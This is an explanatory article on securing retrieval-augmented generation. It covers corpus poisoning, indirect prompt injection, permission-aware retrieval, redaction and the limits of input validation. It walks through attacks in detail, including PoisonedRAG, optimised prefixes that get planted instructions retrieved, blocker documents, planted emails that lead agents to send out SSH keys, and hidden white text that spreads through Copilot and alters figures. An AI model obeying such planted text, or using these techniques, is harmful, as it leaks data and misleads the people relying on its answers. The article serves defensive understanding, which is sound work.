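# Treating a retrieval corpus as untrusted input: validation, permission-aware retrieval and redaction

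## What is a retrieval corpus, and what does it mean to distrust it?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents, called the retrieval corpus, and a language model then writes an answer from the best matches. A team at Facebook AI Research introduced the method in 2020 to address language models' tendency to produce plausible falsehoods and their outdated knowledge (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*). A company can change its assistant's answers by editing a document, without retraining the model, but anyone else who can edit the corpus can change those answers too.

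For example, a company's staff might put questions to such an assistant. Its corpus has three parts, each with different writers and readers.

| Part of the corpus | Who can put text there | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff wiki | Any engineer | All staff |
| Support tickets | Any customer, and the support staff who reply | All staff |
| Personnel files | The personnel office, and job applicants through their CVs | Salaries: only a personnel officer |

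Distrusting this corpus means designing the assistant as if somebody in the middle column has already planted text in it, and somebody will ask for information that, according to the right-hand column, they aren't allowed to see. Both assumptions are plausible. *TriFleetRCA* (2026), which describes an assistant for engineers diagnosing faults in server clusters, assumes an attacker who edits a wiki with many editors, or gets text into a pipeline that indexes tickets, but never touches the machine that runs the model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) includes the same kind of attacker among its standard ones, an outsider who controls web pages, PDFs, emails or tickets that a system may later retrieve.

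### From a document to an answer

Ingestion happens before a user asks a question, sometimes months before. A program fetches each document from its source, and a parser extracts the text. The extracted text can differ from what a person sees. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, an entry in a security non-profit's list of risks for language-model applications, describes a CV that contains instructions in white text on a white background. A recruiter can't see the instructions, but the parser extracts them with the rest of the text.

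The next program cuts the text into chunks, the passages that the system will index and retrieve. According to Mu and colleagues, overly large chunks scatter the model's attention, and overly small ones break up the meaning. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. An index stores the chunks and their embeddings for search.

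Indexing a document can lose the record of who wrote it and who may read it. In the company's own systems, a ticket shows the customer's name, and the personnel system requires a login before it shows a salary. In the index, both are short passages with lists of numbers attached. Each passage keeps its author's identity and its readers' permissions only if whoever built the pipeline chose to store them with it.

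Now a support agent asks whether a customer on an annual plan can have a refund. The retriever embeds the question with the same kind of model and looks for chunks whose embeddings lie near it. A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity. For a question embedding q and a chunk embedding c,

cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖),

the product of the two lists, number by number and summed, divided by their lengths. The result is 1 when they point the same way. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the question be (0.6, 0.8), a chunk from a customer's ticket (0.8, 0.6), and a chunk from the wiki's refund policy (1, 0). All three have length 1, so the ticket scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the policy scores 0.6. The ticket ranks higher, perhaps because the customer happened to phrase the problem much as the agent did. Nothing in the formula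 depends on who wrote the chunk or who is asking.

Many systems then run a second model, called a reranker, which compares the question with the top candidates more closely and reorders them. The system puts the k best chunks, known as the top-k, into a prompt with the question and the developer's instructions. The language model reads the prompt and writes the answer. Chunks outside the top-k have no influence on that answer, so an attacker's text must rank in the top-k to have any effect.

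### One stream of text

The prompt for the refund question might contain a paragraph of instructions from the developer, five chunks, and the agent's question. The model receives these as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and writes its answer by repeatedly predicting the next token. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, identifies the difficulty as the model's lack of any internal distinction between data and instructions. A developer can put labels around the chunks, or use a model trained to favour the developer's words over anything in the documents. Both lower the risk, but the labels are just more tokens in the same sequence, and the training makes the model less likely to obey a document but doesn't rule it out.

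Telephone engineers once had a similar problem, because control signals and voices shared a line and a caller who whistled the right tone could send commands to the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how a new standard in the 1980s moved the control signals to a separate channel, so whistling no longer worked. A language model has no separate channel for instructions. Databases do have something like one, which is why the usual remedy for malicious database input carries over badly to language models.

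This makes indirect prompt injection possible, where an attacker places instructions in content that a model will later read, so that the model follows them. Unlike direct prompt injection, where the attacker is the user and types the instructions into the question box, it requires no access to the assistant. For example, a customer files a ticket containing a sentence addressed to the assistant. Weeks later, a support agent asks about a similar complaint, and the retriever picks the chunk with that sentence, even if no employee has ever opened the ticket. The model then receives the customer's sentence in the same stream as the developer's instructions. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) argues that RAG is especially exposed because the system inserts documents automatically and the model may treat them as trusted context.

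### Where the trust boundary runs

This goes wrong at what security engineers have long called a trust boundary. MITRE's *CWE-501*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes it as a line drawn through a program, with untrusted data on one side and data the program assumes is trustworthy on the other. Validation is meant to let data cross that line. A program violates the boundary when it mixes the two kinds of data in one structure. Programmers then lose track of which data has been checked.

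A RAG prompt by design mixes text written by the developer, text written by the user, and chunks that may come from anybody. For the company's assistant, the boundary therefore has to lie between the sources and the prompt. Text can be checked at two points along the way, when ingestion adds a document to the index and when the retriever takes a chunk from it.

In *RAG security*, Schneider (2026), a consultant who assesses these systems, describes teams that spend hours on filters for the user's question but let the ingestion pipeline through because "that's all internal data". He calls this a trust paradox, since the question and the documents end up in the same prompt. This is one practitioner's impression, and he gives no count, but it is consistent with how at least one commercial product works. AWS sells guardrails, filters that block unwanted content, with Bedrock, its service for building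 on language models. According to AWS's *Query a knowledge base and generate responses based off the retrieved data*, these guardrails apply to the user's input and the model's response, but not to the references that the system retrieves. A ticket can therefore pass from the index into the prompt without going through the filters.

Microsoft's Prompt Shields cover both user prompt attacks, which come from the user, and document attacks, in which a third party hides instructions in a file, an email or a web page. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, the older portal of its Foundry service turns the user prompt shield on by default but leaves the document shield off. Microsoft's published list of default safety policies for its hosted OpenAI models likewise includes injection by the user but has no entry for documents. Part of the reason may be that the document shield works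 only if the developer formats the prompt so that the filter can tell which parts are documents, which a default setting can't do.

Trusting a corpus can be reasonable when its sources are known in advance and few people have write access. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) notes that many deployments meet these conditions. A law firm that indexes only published statutes, for example, has little to fear from its own index. The company in the table can't rely on this argument once it indexes its first support ticket, because "internal" then describes where the text is stored and indicates little about who wrote it.

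Research has followed a similar pattern to practice. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 135 works by the stage of the pipeline where each mainly acts. Of the 64 papers on attacks, 42 cover attacks that begin by planting or altering content before retrieval, while four of the 56 papers on defences focus mainly on that stage. The other 52 focus on the search, the model's handling of what it finds, or access and privacy. Later defences can still stop a planted document, so these counts overstate the gap, but most of the defence work starts from a corpus that already contains the bad text.

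### Can it be believed, and may this person see it?

Distrusting a corpus means questioning two things that security treats separately. One is integrity, or whether the assistant can believe a text and safely read it, and the other is confidentiality, or whether the person asking may see it. Xu and colleagues define an attack on integrity as one that pushes the system to produce, retrieve or act on content the attacker chose, and an attack on confidentiality as one that infers or extracts protected knowledge. They add availability, which an attacker undermines by making the assistant refuse or fail to answer. Planted documents can cause this too, so checking what enters the corpus is also relevant to availability.

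Text in the corpus can undermine integrity in two ways, by stating something false or by giving the assistant instructions. An engineer with a grudge could change the refund period on the wiki from 30 days to 90, and the assistant would report the false figure as it reports any other. A check that looks for instructions would miss the change because the page contains none. The customer's ticket, which has a sentence addressed to the assistant, does harm if the assistant obeys it. Corpus poisoning means adding or altering documents so that the system retrieves them and gives an answer the attacker chose. The term covers both cases when the attacker wants a particular answer.

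Confidentiality can fail without an attacker. Suppose an engineer asks, out of curiosity, what senior engineers earn at the company, and the most similar chunk in the index is a colleague's salary record. The record is accurate and contains nothing harmful to the model, so it passes every integrity test.

A document's confidentiality doesn't show whether its text can be trusted. A wiki page may be open to all staff and wrong. A CV in the personnel files is confidential, but an outsider wrote it, so the most closely guarded part of the corpus also holds some of its least trustworthy text. When OWASP (2026) revised its list of risks in August, prompt injection stayed first and disclosure of sensitive information came second, as SC Media reported. The two risks can also combine. If a personnel officer asks about pay disputes, the top-k results might include both a salary record, which the officer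 may read, and the customer's ticket with its planted sentence. This retrieval violates no permissions, but it puts an outsider's instruction in the same prompt as the salary record. The potential damage depends on what the assistant can do besides answer the officer, such as send a message or display a link.

### The three defences

Validation addresses the corpus's integrity by checking documents before they enter the index, and chunks after the retriever selects them, for signs that somebody has planted or altered them.

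Permission-aware retrieval addresses confidentiality by returning only chunks that the user is allowed to read. The search itself must therefore receive the user's identity. Schneider contrasts this with checking permissions only in the application layer. With permission-aware retrieval, the engineer's question about pay returns no salary records, however similar their text is to the question.

Redaction removes or replaces sensitive text, such as names or account numbers, before the model can read it. It also protects confidentiality, but by changing the text rather than restricting who can access it. In a guide to protecting sensitive data on Bedrock, AWS presents redaction before storage and role-based access as two separate designs, and warns that sensitive data left in at ingestion can appear in an answer to an unauthorized user.

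None of these controls can replace another. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang make the general point that a control protects only the place where it acts. Measures against a model memorising its training data, for instance, do not stop a search from returning too much. In the company's case, a permission check lets everyone retrieve the falsified refund page, since all staff may read the wiki, and a validator that works perfectly still admits every correct salary. Redaction applies to all readers alike. If ingestion replaces each salary with a placeholder, the curious engineer can't learn the salary from the record, but the personnel officer, who is entitled to the figure, has to look it up elsewhere.

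## How does an attacker get into the corpus, and what can they do there?

To influence the assistant's answers, an attacker has to get text into a source the pipeline indexes. They often don't need to break in, because they can use the same form, inbox or edit button as everyone else.

| Way in | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Public web pages | A website, or an account on a site that lets visitors edit or comment |
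| Support tickets | A customer account, or sometimes only an email address |
| Email | The address of an employee whose mailbox the assistant searches |
| Shared drives | A file that an employee will save or accept |
| Wikis | An employee's account, the attacker's own or a stolen one |
| Connectors | Control of a program that copies documents into the pipeline, or of its login |
| The assistant's own text | Influence over an earlier answer, summary or memory |

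In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) suggest that an attacker could get text into a corpus of public pages by publishing fake news, hosting malicious websites or editing Wikipedia. They cite an earlier study that conservatively estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. They suggest that an insider could add text to a company's private corpus.

The person who adds a hostile file to a shared drive may be honest. En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), a blog post by the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy, gives the example of an employee who downloads a market analysis from a trusted website, unaware that somebody has compromised the site and hidden instructions in the document. If the employee saves the file to the shared drive, the drive may well list the employee as the file's owner. A compromised connector can be similarly misleading.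 Connectors log in to sources such as the ticket system and copy their documents into the corpus, so whoever controls a connector can submit text in the name of any source it serves.

The last route in the table is the easiest to overlook. Many assistants keep notes from past conversations and search them later. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants that plan their own searches, compares this to RAG over the assistant's own history and lists poisoning of this memory among the main risks. Ordinary summaries can also spread planted text. If the company's assistant summarises each week's tickets and posts the result on the wiki, a customer's planted sentence can move from a ticket to a page whose recorded author is the company's own software.

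### The least trusted writer

The tianpan.co engineering blog post *Your RAG Corpus Trust Boundary Is Whoever Can Write to Its Sources* distinguishes between people who control the pipeline and people who control the text it reads. A few engineers can change a company's ingestion code, but if that code reads from the support portal, every customer with an account can add text to the corpus. If the company also indexed public reviews, anyone on the internet could add text. The post argues that defences must be strong enough for the worst writer in each of these groups, not just the average one.

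The corpus is only as trustworthy as the least trusted person who can write to any of its sources. Even with strict control over who edits the wiki, a ticket can outrank the wiki's refund policy, as in the earlier example.

The risk grows with the number of people who can write to the corpus. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would plant something malicious, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person would do so is about 0.2% among 20 engineers and 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63%, among 10,000 customers. Anyone who steals the password of a person with write access can also write to the corpus.

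The rule describes what an attacker could do. A system that records provenance (where each document came from and who could have changed it) can relax the rule by trusting tickets less than wiki pages. An attacker also needs more than write access, since a malicious ticket has no effect until a search returns it.

### Two conditions

Zou and colleagues derive two conditions that a planted text must meet. The retriever has to select it for the question the attacker cares about, and the text then has to change what the model writes. Let D be the corpus, P the planted text, Q the question and R the answer the attacker wants. The conditions are

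P ∈ top-k(Q, D ∪ {P})

LLM(Q, P) = R.

The second line describes a test in which the model receives the planted text alone. A real prompt also contains other chunks, which may contradict the planted text, so a text that passes the test is likely to work but may still fail.

The score a planted chunk needs to meet the first condition depends on the rest of the corpus. Suppose the system passes five chunks to the model, and the five best genuine chunks for the refund question score 0.90, 0.86, 0.83, 0.80 and 0.78. A planted chunk that scores 0.79 replaces the last of these. An attacker who can't see the corpus doesn't know what score is needed and has to make the planted chunk score as high as possible.

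The two conditions can conflict. A document that only repeats the question would rank very well but give the model nothing false to report. A bare command to the assistant may not resemble any question people ask, so it may not be retrieved. Zou and colleagues therefore build each text from two parts, one for each condition, and most of the later attacks in this section do the same.

An attack's success rate is then a product:

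P(success) = P(selected) × P(effect, given selection).

Much early research on indirect prompt injection measured only the second factor, because the researchers placed the hostile text in the prompt themselves.

### PoisonedRAG: five texts among millions

*PoisonedRAG*, which appeared as a preprint in 2024 and at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, measured both factors together. Zou and colleagues took a corpus of 2,681,468 texts that accompanies Natural Questions, a standard question set. They chose a false answer for each target question and planted five texts per question in the corpus. In their main setting, the attacker could not read the corpus, query the language model or access the retriever. The system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions. The abstract gives a more general figure of 90%.

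The result showed that a corpus's size offers little protection. The planted texts were only five in 2.7 million, or about two in a million, but the proportion that matters is their share of the prompt. The system passed five chunks to the model, so the planted texts could fill all five places and leave no correct text to contradict them. The attacker did have to know the question in advance.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that attackers often can't insert enough texts to outnumber the correct ones. Their own attack uses a single text per question. PoisonedRAG's method succeeds less often with one text than with five. In a later test on Natural Questions with the open model Llama-2-7B, its success rate with one text was 58%.

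*PoisonedRAG* tested language models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, so it would be a mistake to read the 97% as the failure rate of a current assistant.

### One text, and the problem of being found

That later test comes from *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, a January 2026 preprint by Chang, Bao and colleagues and the most thorough study of the first condition. It used 11 public search benchmarks, with corpora of about 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, in fields such as medicine, finance and fact-checking. For each of 100 questions per corpus, the researchers planted one text containing an instruction to the model and checked whether it reached the top five results.

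When the planted document contained only the instruction, the retriever never selected it on any of the 11 corpora. A customer who simply types a command into a ticket will therefore usually fail to reach anyone who asks an ordinary question. The researchers then put a short string of words before the instruction, chosen by a program to bring the text's embedding close to the question's. With five to ten tokens of such text, the retriever selected the planted document almost every time on seven of the corpora. The harder ones, such as MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages, took about 15 tokens for the selection rate to exceed 80%.

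The attacker in this experiment needed to know the question and have ordinary paid access to the embedding model. The cost was about $0.21 per question with OpenAI's or Voyage AI's model. Chang and colleagues report that paraphrasing the question lowered retrieval by less than ten percentage points on most corpora.

The attack's success depended on how well the genuine documents already matched the question, while corpus size again made no visible difference. On MS MARCO, the fifth-best genuine document had a similarity to the question of about 0.82 where the attack failed and 0.75 where it succeeded. An attacker should therefore find it easiest to target questions that the company's own documents barely cover.

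The paper's summary reports near-total retrieval "across 11 benchmarks and 8 embedding models". The researchers tested the 11 corpora with only one small open embedding model, and compared the eight models on only one corpus, a set of financial questions. On that corpus, seven of the eight models retrieved the planted text every time, and OpenAI's retrieved it 90% of the time. Newer and larger embedding models were no safer, at least there.

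An attacker who guesses the wrong embedding model does worse. Text prepared for any of the other seven models reached the top five results for OpenAI's model at most 30% of the time, although text prepared for OpenAI's model worked on the eight models 74% of the time on average. Chang and colleagues left out rerankers and hybrid search, which combines embeddings with keyword matching. Both are common in commercial systems, and either might rank a text lower if its opening words make little sense, but this is an untested guess.

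The same paper tests the full attack on an email assistant. The researchers took one user's mailbox from the published Enron emails and had a language model write ten questions that this user might often ask. They then planted one email per question. In the setup that produced the most quoted result, several GPT-4o agents divided the work, and one could run code. The user asked for something harmless, such as a summary of how to evaluate a deal. In 80% of runs, the agents ran the attacker's program and sent out the user's SSH keys, files that let whoever holds them log in to other computers.

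That 80% depended heavily on how the agents were arranged. When a single GPT-4o agent did all the work, an attack with the same aim succeeded in 2 to 4% of runs. Chang and colleagues suggest that, with several agents, the one that runs code never sees the hostile email, only a request from another agent it trusts. Getting the email retrieved was also easier in one person's mailbox than in the large corpora. An email that simply repeated the user's question reached the top five results every time in four of the five email tests, including this one, and with that method the keys still leaked in 56% of runs.

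In the fifth, the email tried to spread a phishing link. With the question repeated, the retriever selected the email 56% of the time and the assistant sent the link in 38% of runs. With the prepared text, the retriever always selected the email and the assistant sent the link in 66% of runs. Once the email was retrieved, the assistant sent the link about two-thirds of the time with either text, so the whole increase came from the retriever selecting the email more often.

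The email tests used only two language models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024. Newer models may follow the instructions in such emails less often, but a better language model would not change which documents the search returns, because that depends on the embedding model.

### Four aims

Attackers who meet both conditions can have quite different goals, and each study measures success differently, so the studies' percentages can't be used to rank the attacks.

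One aim is to make the system give a false answer, as with the altered refund period. An attacker might also plant a claim that a company faces bankruptcy or that one brand is better than its rivals. They can plant several documents that support one another, each plausible enough on its own to pass a filter at ingestion.

An attacker can also have the assistant carry out an instruction. How often this works depends heavily on the instruction. In the single-agent email tests, GPT-4o sent a phishing link to all the user's contacts in 92 to 99% of runs, but gave a fixed answer dictated by the attacker in only 2 to 16%. Chang and colleagues report that the model was less likely to act on text that looked openly harmful than to complete routine office work. An instruction should therefore be more likely to work if it resembles a normal task.

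A third aim is to stop the assistant from answering. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, call a document that does this a blocker. A business owner might plant one among customer reviews to stop an assistant from summarising the complaints, or an employee might use one to hide complaints from a manager. Users can't check a refusal against the facts as they could a false answer, and assistants decline so many questions for lack of information or on safety grounds that one more looks normal.

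Shafran and colleagues planted one blocker document per question and counted a success when the system stopped answering a question it had answered before. They tested 100 questions from each of two datasets on six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The blockers stopped 28 to 73% of the answers, depending on the model and the setup. Each blocker began by repeating its question, and over 97% of them ranked in the top five results for that question. None turned up for any of the other questions, so a user who tried the assistant on another subject would notice nothing wrong.

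To prepare a blocker, a document that stops the assistant from answering a question, the attacker has to know the exact question and be able to query the assistant repeatedly, editing the document between attempts. The text need not contain an instruction, so a check for instructions may miss it. A plain instruction to refuse often worked too, and it worked better than the blockers in many of the tests on Natural Questions. Blockers prepared against one model seldom worked on another. Shafran and colleagues also prepared blockers directly against larger commercial models, using only ten questions for each, and stopped one answer from GPT-4o and three each from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. These numbers are too small to compare the models. Across all the models they studied, those with higher scores on a standard safety benchmark tended to be more vulnerable, perhaps because a model trained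 to decline dangerous questions is easier to mislead into treating a question as dangerous.

The fourth aim is to steal private data. The hostile text has to lead the assistant to the data, and the assistant needs a way to send it out, such as an email, a web request or code it can run. Examples include the leaked SSH keys and EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw that let a single email extract private data from Microsoft's Copilot. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* describes a more recent flaw in Outlook, also found by Måløy, in which hidden instructions in an outsider's email could make Copilot insert internal material into a reply to that outsider. As with the personnel officer's question, a permission check doesn't stop this, because the assistant reads on behalf of an employee who is allowed to see the material.

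### What people found outside the laboratory in 2026

Planted instructions are now easy to find on the public web, although most are crude. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched a crawl of 1.2 billion web addresses for thousands of known phrasings, added results from two services that scan internet-connected machines, and checked the matches by hand. They confirmed 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages. About eight pages per million in the main crawl contained such instructions.

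Site operators placed 78% of these instructions on their own sites, and visitors' comments and posts accounted for 1.4%. About 8,900 were meant to disrupt the AI systems that read them, usually by making the systems produce garbage, and some 4,100 were requests to leave personal or copyrighted material alone. Only 13 were meant to steal data. About half of all the instructions were in HTTP headers, technical information that a web server sends with a page, so an ingestion pipeline that stores only the page's text would never index them.

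Khodayari and colleagues also asked 13 models to summarise pages that contained such instructions, in 5,200 trials. The models complied at most 8% of the time, when smaller models received the page as plain text, and only 0.2 to 1.1% of the time when the input kept the page's structure. RAG ingestion often strips pages down to plain text, the format in which the instructions worked best. The low rates reflect the attackers' limited skill as well as the models' resistance, since 54 stock templates accounted for 95% of the instructions. A search for known phrasings also misses pages that only state something false, so this study doesn't measure how common that kind of poisoning is.

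Google searched several versions of the same public archive and reported in April 2026 that malicious cases had risen by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gave no counts. Its researchers saw little sophistication and few attempts at theft, though the archive leaves out most social media. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported its first case of somebody using such instructions to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements.

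Attackers have also targeted email and assistants' memories. In October, the security company Barracuda described a phishing email that carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden instructions for the AI assistant (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). If the recipient overlooked the message, the assistant's summary could present it as legitimate or urgent. An assistant that summarises the whole inbox reads every new message, so an email like this reaches the model without having to rank highly in a search. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. Microsoft observed "numerous real-world attempts" to plant lasting product recommendations in assistants' memories through links that insert a prompt when clicked.

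In the most detailed disclosure of the year, the researcher Måløy showed that instructions hidden in one document can spread to others through Copilot in Microsoft Word. The instructions are in white text. When an employee uses the document as source material, Copilot follows the instructions, changes the new document and copies the hidden text into it. In Måløy's demonstration, Copilot halved the figures in a financial report. A colleague who later draws on that report can set off the same process again, even if the original file no longer exists. Måløy did not report any criminal use.

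Måløy reported the flaw on 6 March 2026 and published on 28 July, after 144 days of coordination with Microsoft. In April, a new editing feature stopped the original wording from working, but Måløy got through again within a week by giving Copilot a different task. On 14 July Microsoft moved Copilot to a newer model, GPT-5.5. The next day the attack worked on GPT-5.6, the latest model then available. En Klype Salt gives no success rate, so the episode shows that the attack could still work on newer models, but not how often. It also reports that no robust fix existed at publication. Google's security team is similarly cautious about its own products. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one solves and moves on from.

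An employee may attach the hostile document by hand, but according to iTnews, Copilot can also find it while searching the user's OneDrive, Microsoft's online file storage, for relevant material. In that case, the document only has to be on the drive and match the request. According to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*, the hidden text spreads only when somebody drafts or edits with Copilot while an infected file is among the sources. That may happen often in an office where people routinely write reports from earlier reports.

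## How far does input validation carry over to text that a model reads?

Web developers have long had to assume that anyone might type anything into a form, so they usually rely on input validation. A program checks each input against a description of what it should look like, then repairs or rejects whatever doesn't match. Most validation checks have useful counterparts for a retrieval corpus, but the main remedy for attacks on databases has none.

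### Checks on an ordinary form

Suppose a customer uses the company's support portal to complain about a refused refund. The form has fields for surname, category, purchase date and message, and the customer can attach a file.

The program first converts the input to canonical form, a single standard way of writing the same content. A computer can store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent, and a check for one version will miss the other. The program then uses an allowlist to restrict a field to known good values. The category must be billing, technical or account, and the program rejects anything else, whatever the sender's intent. If a field has too many possible values to list, the program checks type and length instead. The purchase date must be a real date, and the message must stay under, say, 5,000 characters.

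These checks do little for free text, because an honest customer may write almost anything in it. The danger comes when a program builds a database command by pasting the customer's text between quotation marks. For a customer named O'Brien, the result is

```
SELECT * FROM tickets WHERE surname = 'O'Brien'
```

The apostrophe in O'Brien closes the quotation early, so the database parses the remaining letters as part of the command and returns an error message. In an SQL injection attack, an attacker can put a fragment of SQL, the database's command language, after the apostrophe and make the database return every customer's tickets.

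A parameterised query prevents it by sending the command and the value separately:

```
SELECT * FROM tickets WHERE surname = ?
```

The database parses the command before it handles the value. It then compares the surname column with the whole input as a single value, even if the input contains apostrophes. The program doesn't have to recognise hostile input, because no input can change the command.

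### The same checks on a chunk

The portal stores the ticket, and the ingestion pipeline picks it up for the assistant. Suppose this customer is an attacker. The attachment is a PDF containing a line of white text addressed to the assistant, with invisible characters between some of its letters, and a link to an outside website. The message box contains an ordinary complaint, which mentions in passing that the company refunds annual plans for 90 days, when the real period is 30.

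| Check at ingestion | Result for this ticket |
|---|---|
| File type and size | Passes: a small PDF |
| Schema for structured fields | Passes: real date, valid category |
| Encoding and invisible characters | Finds the invisible characters and removes them |
| Extracted text against visible text | Finds the white line |
| Links | Finds an address that isn't on the allowlist |
| Source label | Passes: "customer, through the portal", which is true |
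| Any of the above, applied to the 90-day claim | Finds nothing |

Canonical form matters more here than on a web form, because the person who reviews a document and the model that reads it may receive different text. Unicode includes characters with no visible shape, which a model can still receive as tokens. The pipeline should remove these before it runs any other check, and it should work on the parser's output, since that is what the model will read. However, deleting every invisible character would damage ordinary text in some languages. Persian spelling, for example, uses one to keep certain letters from joining.

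To find hidden text, a program can read the text's colour and size from the file, or it can turn the page into an image, run character recognition on it and compare the result with the extracted text. Such a check would catch the CV in OWASP's example and the Word documents that Måløy used to spread instructions through Copilot. The program has to compare the text's colour with its actual background, or it will flag every table with white headings on a dark band.

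Allowlists work for file types, sources and link destinations. Links need a separate check because an assistant that displays a link or loads an image from an outside address can leak private data in the request. The pipeline can remove a link from the chunk and leave it in the original document for human readers.

A required source label works like a mandatory field. The pipeline rejects any chunk that arrives without a record of its origin, its author's group and its permitted readers, which preserves information that indexing otherwise tends to lose. The check confirms only that a label exists, so a false label from a compromised connector would pass.

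Length limits help least. They stop someone from flooding the index with one enormous file, but a hostile instruction fits in a sentence. Chang and colleagues needed only about 15 extra tokens to get one retrieved, even from the harder collections.

### Form and meaning

All of these checks concern a text's form, meaning how somebody wrote, stored and labelled it, and a program can settle each one with a fixed rule. They take few resources to run, and they stop the attacker from hiding an instruction from human readers. But the customer can type the same instruction into the message box in plain black letters, without a link, and the ticket will pass every check in the table.

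Validation that checks meaning would have to decide whether a sentence is harmful. SQL has a formal grammar, so software can determine which characters belong to a command, but English has no grammatical category for sentences that will mislead a language model. A rule against imperatives would reject most of the staff wiki, which is largely instructions for engineers, and many tickets, since customers write to ask for things. The same request to send a copy of a conversation to a second address could come from a customer who has changed email accounts or from a thief.

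Blocking known bad phrases has a similar weakness. David C advises developers to be wary of it, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. Trained detectors, which learn from examples of attacks, go beyond fixed phrases but still have trouble with ambiguous text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on 12 published defences, four of them detectors, using methods adapted to each defence. Many of the texts that got past the detectors did not look harmful or openly try to override the user. A detector strict enough to catch them would also reject many more harmless texts.

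The 90-day claim is harder still to catch, because it is a well-formed English sentence with no instruction in it. A range check could reject a refund period of 9,000 days, but 90 days is plausible, even though it isn't this company's policy. To reject the claim, a program must know the true period, and the ticket doesn't contain it. Statistical filters at ingestion and comparisons between retrieved chunks check for indirect signs that a claim like this is false.

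### Why prompt injection isn't SQL injection

Developers commonly write a prompt as a template, with fixed instructions and a placeholder for the retrieved text. The placeholder looks like the question mark in the parameterised SQL command, but the program fills it before the model reads anything, just as the careless program inserted O'Brien's surname into its command. The model therefore receives one continuous text.

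David C argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a similar fix. A database handles commands and values differently, and a parameterised query keeps them separate. A language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data, so developers try to impose one by detecting attacks, marking data and training the model to favour instructions over data. He concludes that they may never eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

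David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", a security term for a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable", so he recommends using safeguards that don't depend on a model to limit what it can do once confused. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. SQL injection peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few had protected them. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their software.

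He also cites a simple rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule would stop the ticket from doing much harm, but it would also make the assistant less useful to support agents, who need both the ticket and the staff wiki. A customer can't read the wiki, so an assistant that strictly followed the rule couldn't consult it while a ticket was in its prompt.

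The argument is convincing that models offer no guarantee. A database makes SQL injection impossible by handling values separately from the query, but no known mechanism in a model makes it impossible for the model to obey instructions in a ticket. The argument is less convincing about how often this will happen, because a model that processes everything as tokens can still learn to treat some tokens differently from others. Experiments are needed to measure how well it learns this.

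The comparison also leaves out that a parameterised query doesn't check whether a value is correct. It stops the value from changing the command, but it would store the false 90-day refund period as readily as the true one. Even a perfect equivalent for language models would therefore not catch the false claim.

Part of the old remedy still works where an answer fits in a structured field. The company could keep its refund periods in a database table, and the assistant's software could look up the figure for annual plans with a parameterised query and display it directly, so no customer's prose would affect the number. This works for refund periods and opening hours, but not for a question such as why customers are cancelling, because answering it requires reading what they wrote.

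### Marking retrieved text as data

The simplest attempt to imitate a parameterised query is to show the model which text is data. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), by Hines and colleagues, describes three ways to change retrieved text so that its origin is more obvious to the model but its meaning stays the same. Delimiting puts special markers before and after the text. Marking runs a signal through the whole text, for example by replacing every space with an unusual character. Encoding rewrites the text in a scheme such as Base64, which a capable model can decode. In each case, the developer's instructions explain the change and tell the model not to obey anything in the altered text.

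Marking would leave the customer's sentence from the support ticket in the prompt but add markers between its words, which the developer's sentences would not have. Hines and colleagues reported that spotlighting significantly reduced successful attacks across several tasks and models.

A later paper, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), raises doubts about why this defence works. It describes a version for email that inserts a warning token every eight characters into the sender, subject and body. Experiments with the settings indicated that the benefit came mainly from breaking up the tokens of typical attack phrases, which made the model less likely to react to them. The model could still summarise the emails about as well as before. If this explanation is right, the model hasn't learned much about where the text came from, and an attack that doesn't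 depend on familiar phrases should be more likely to succeed. According to the paper, the defence will probably also work poorly against attacks in some languages.

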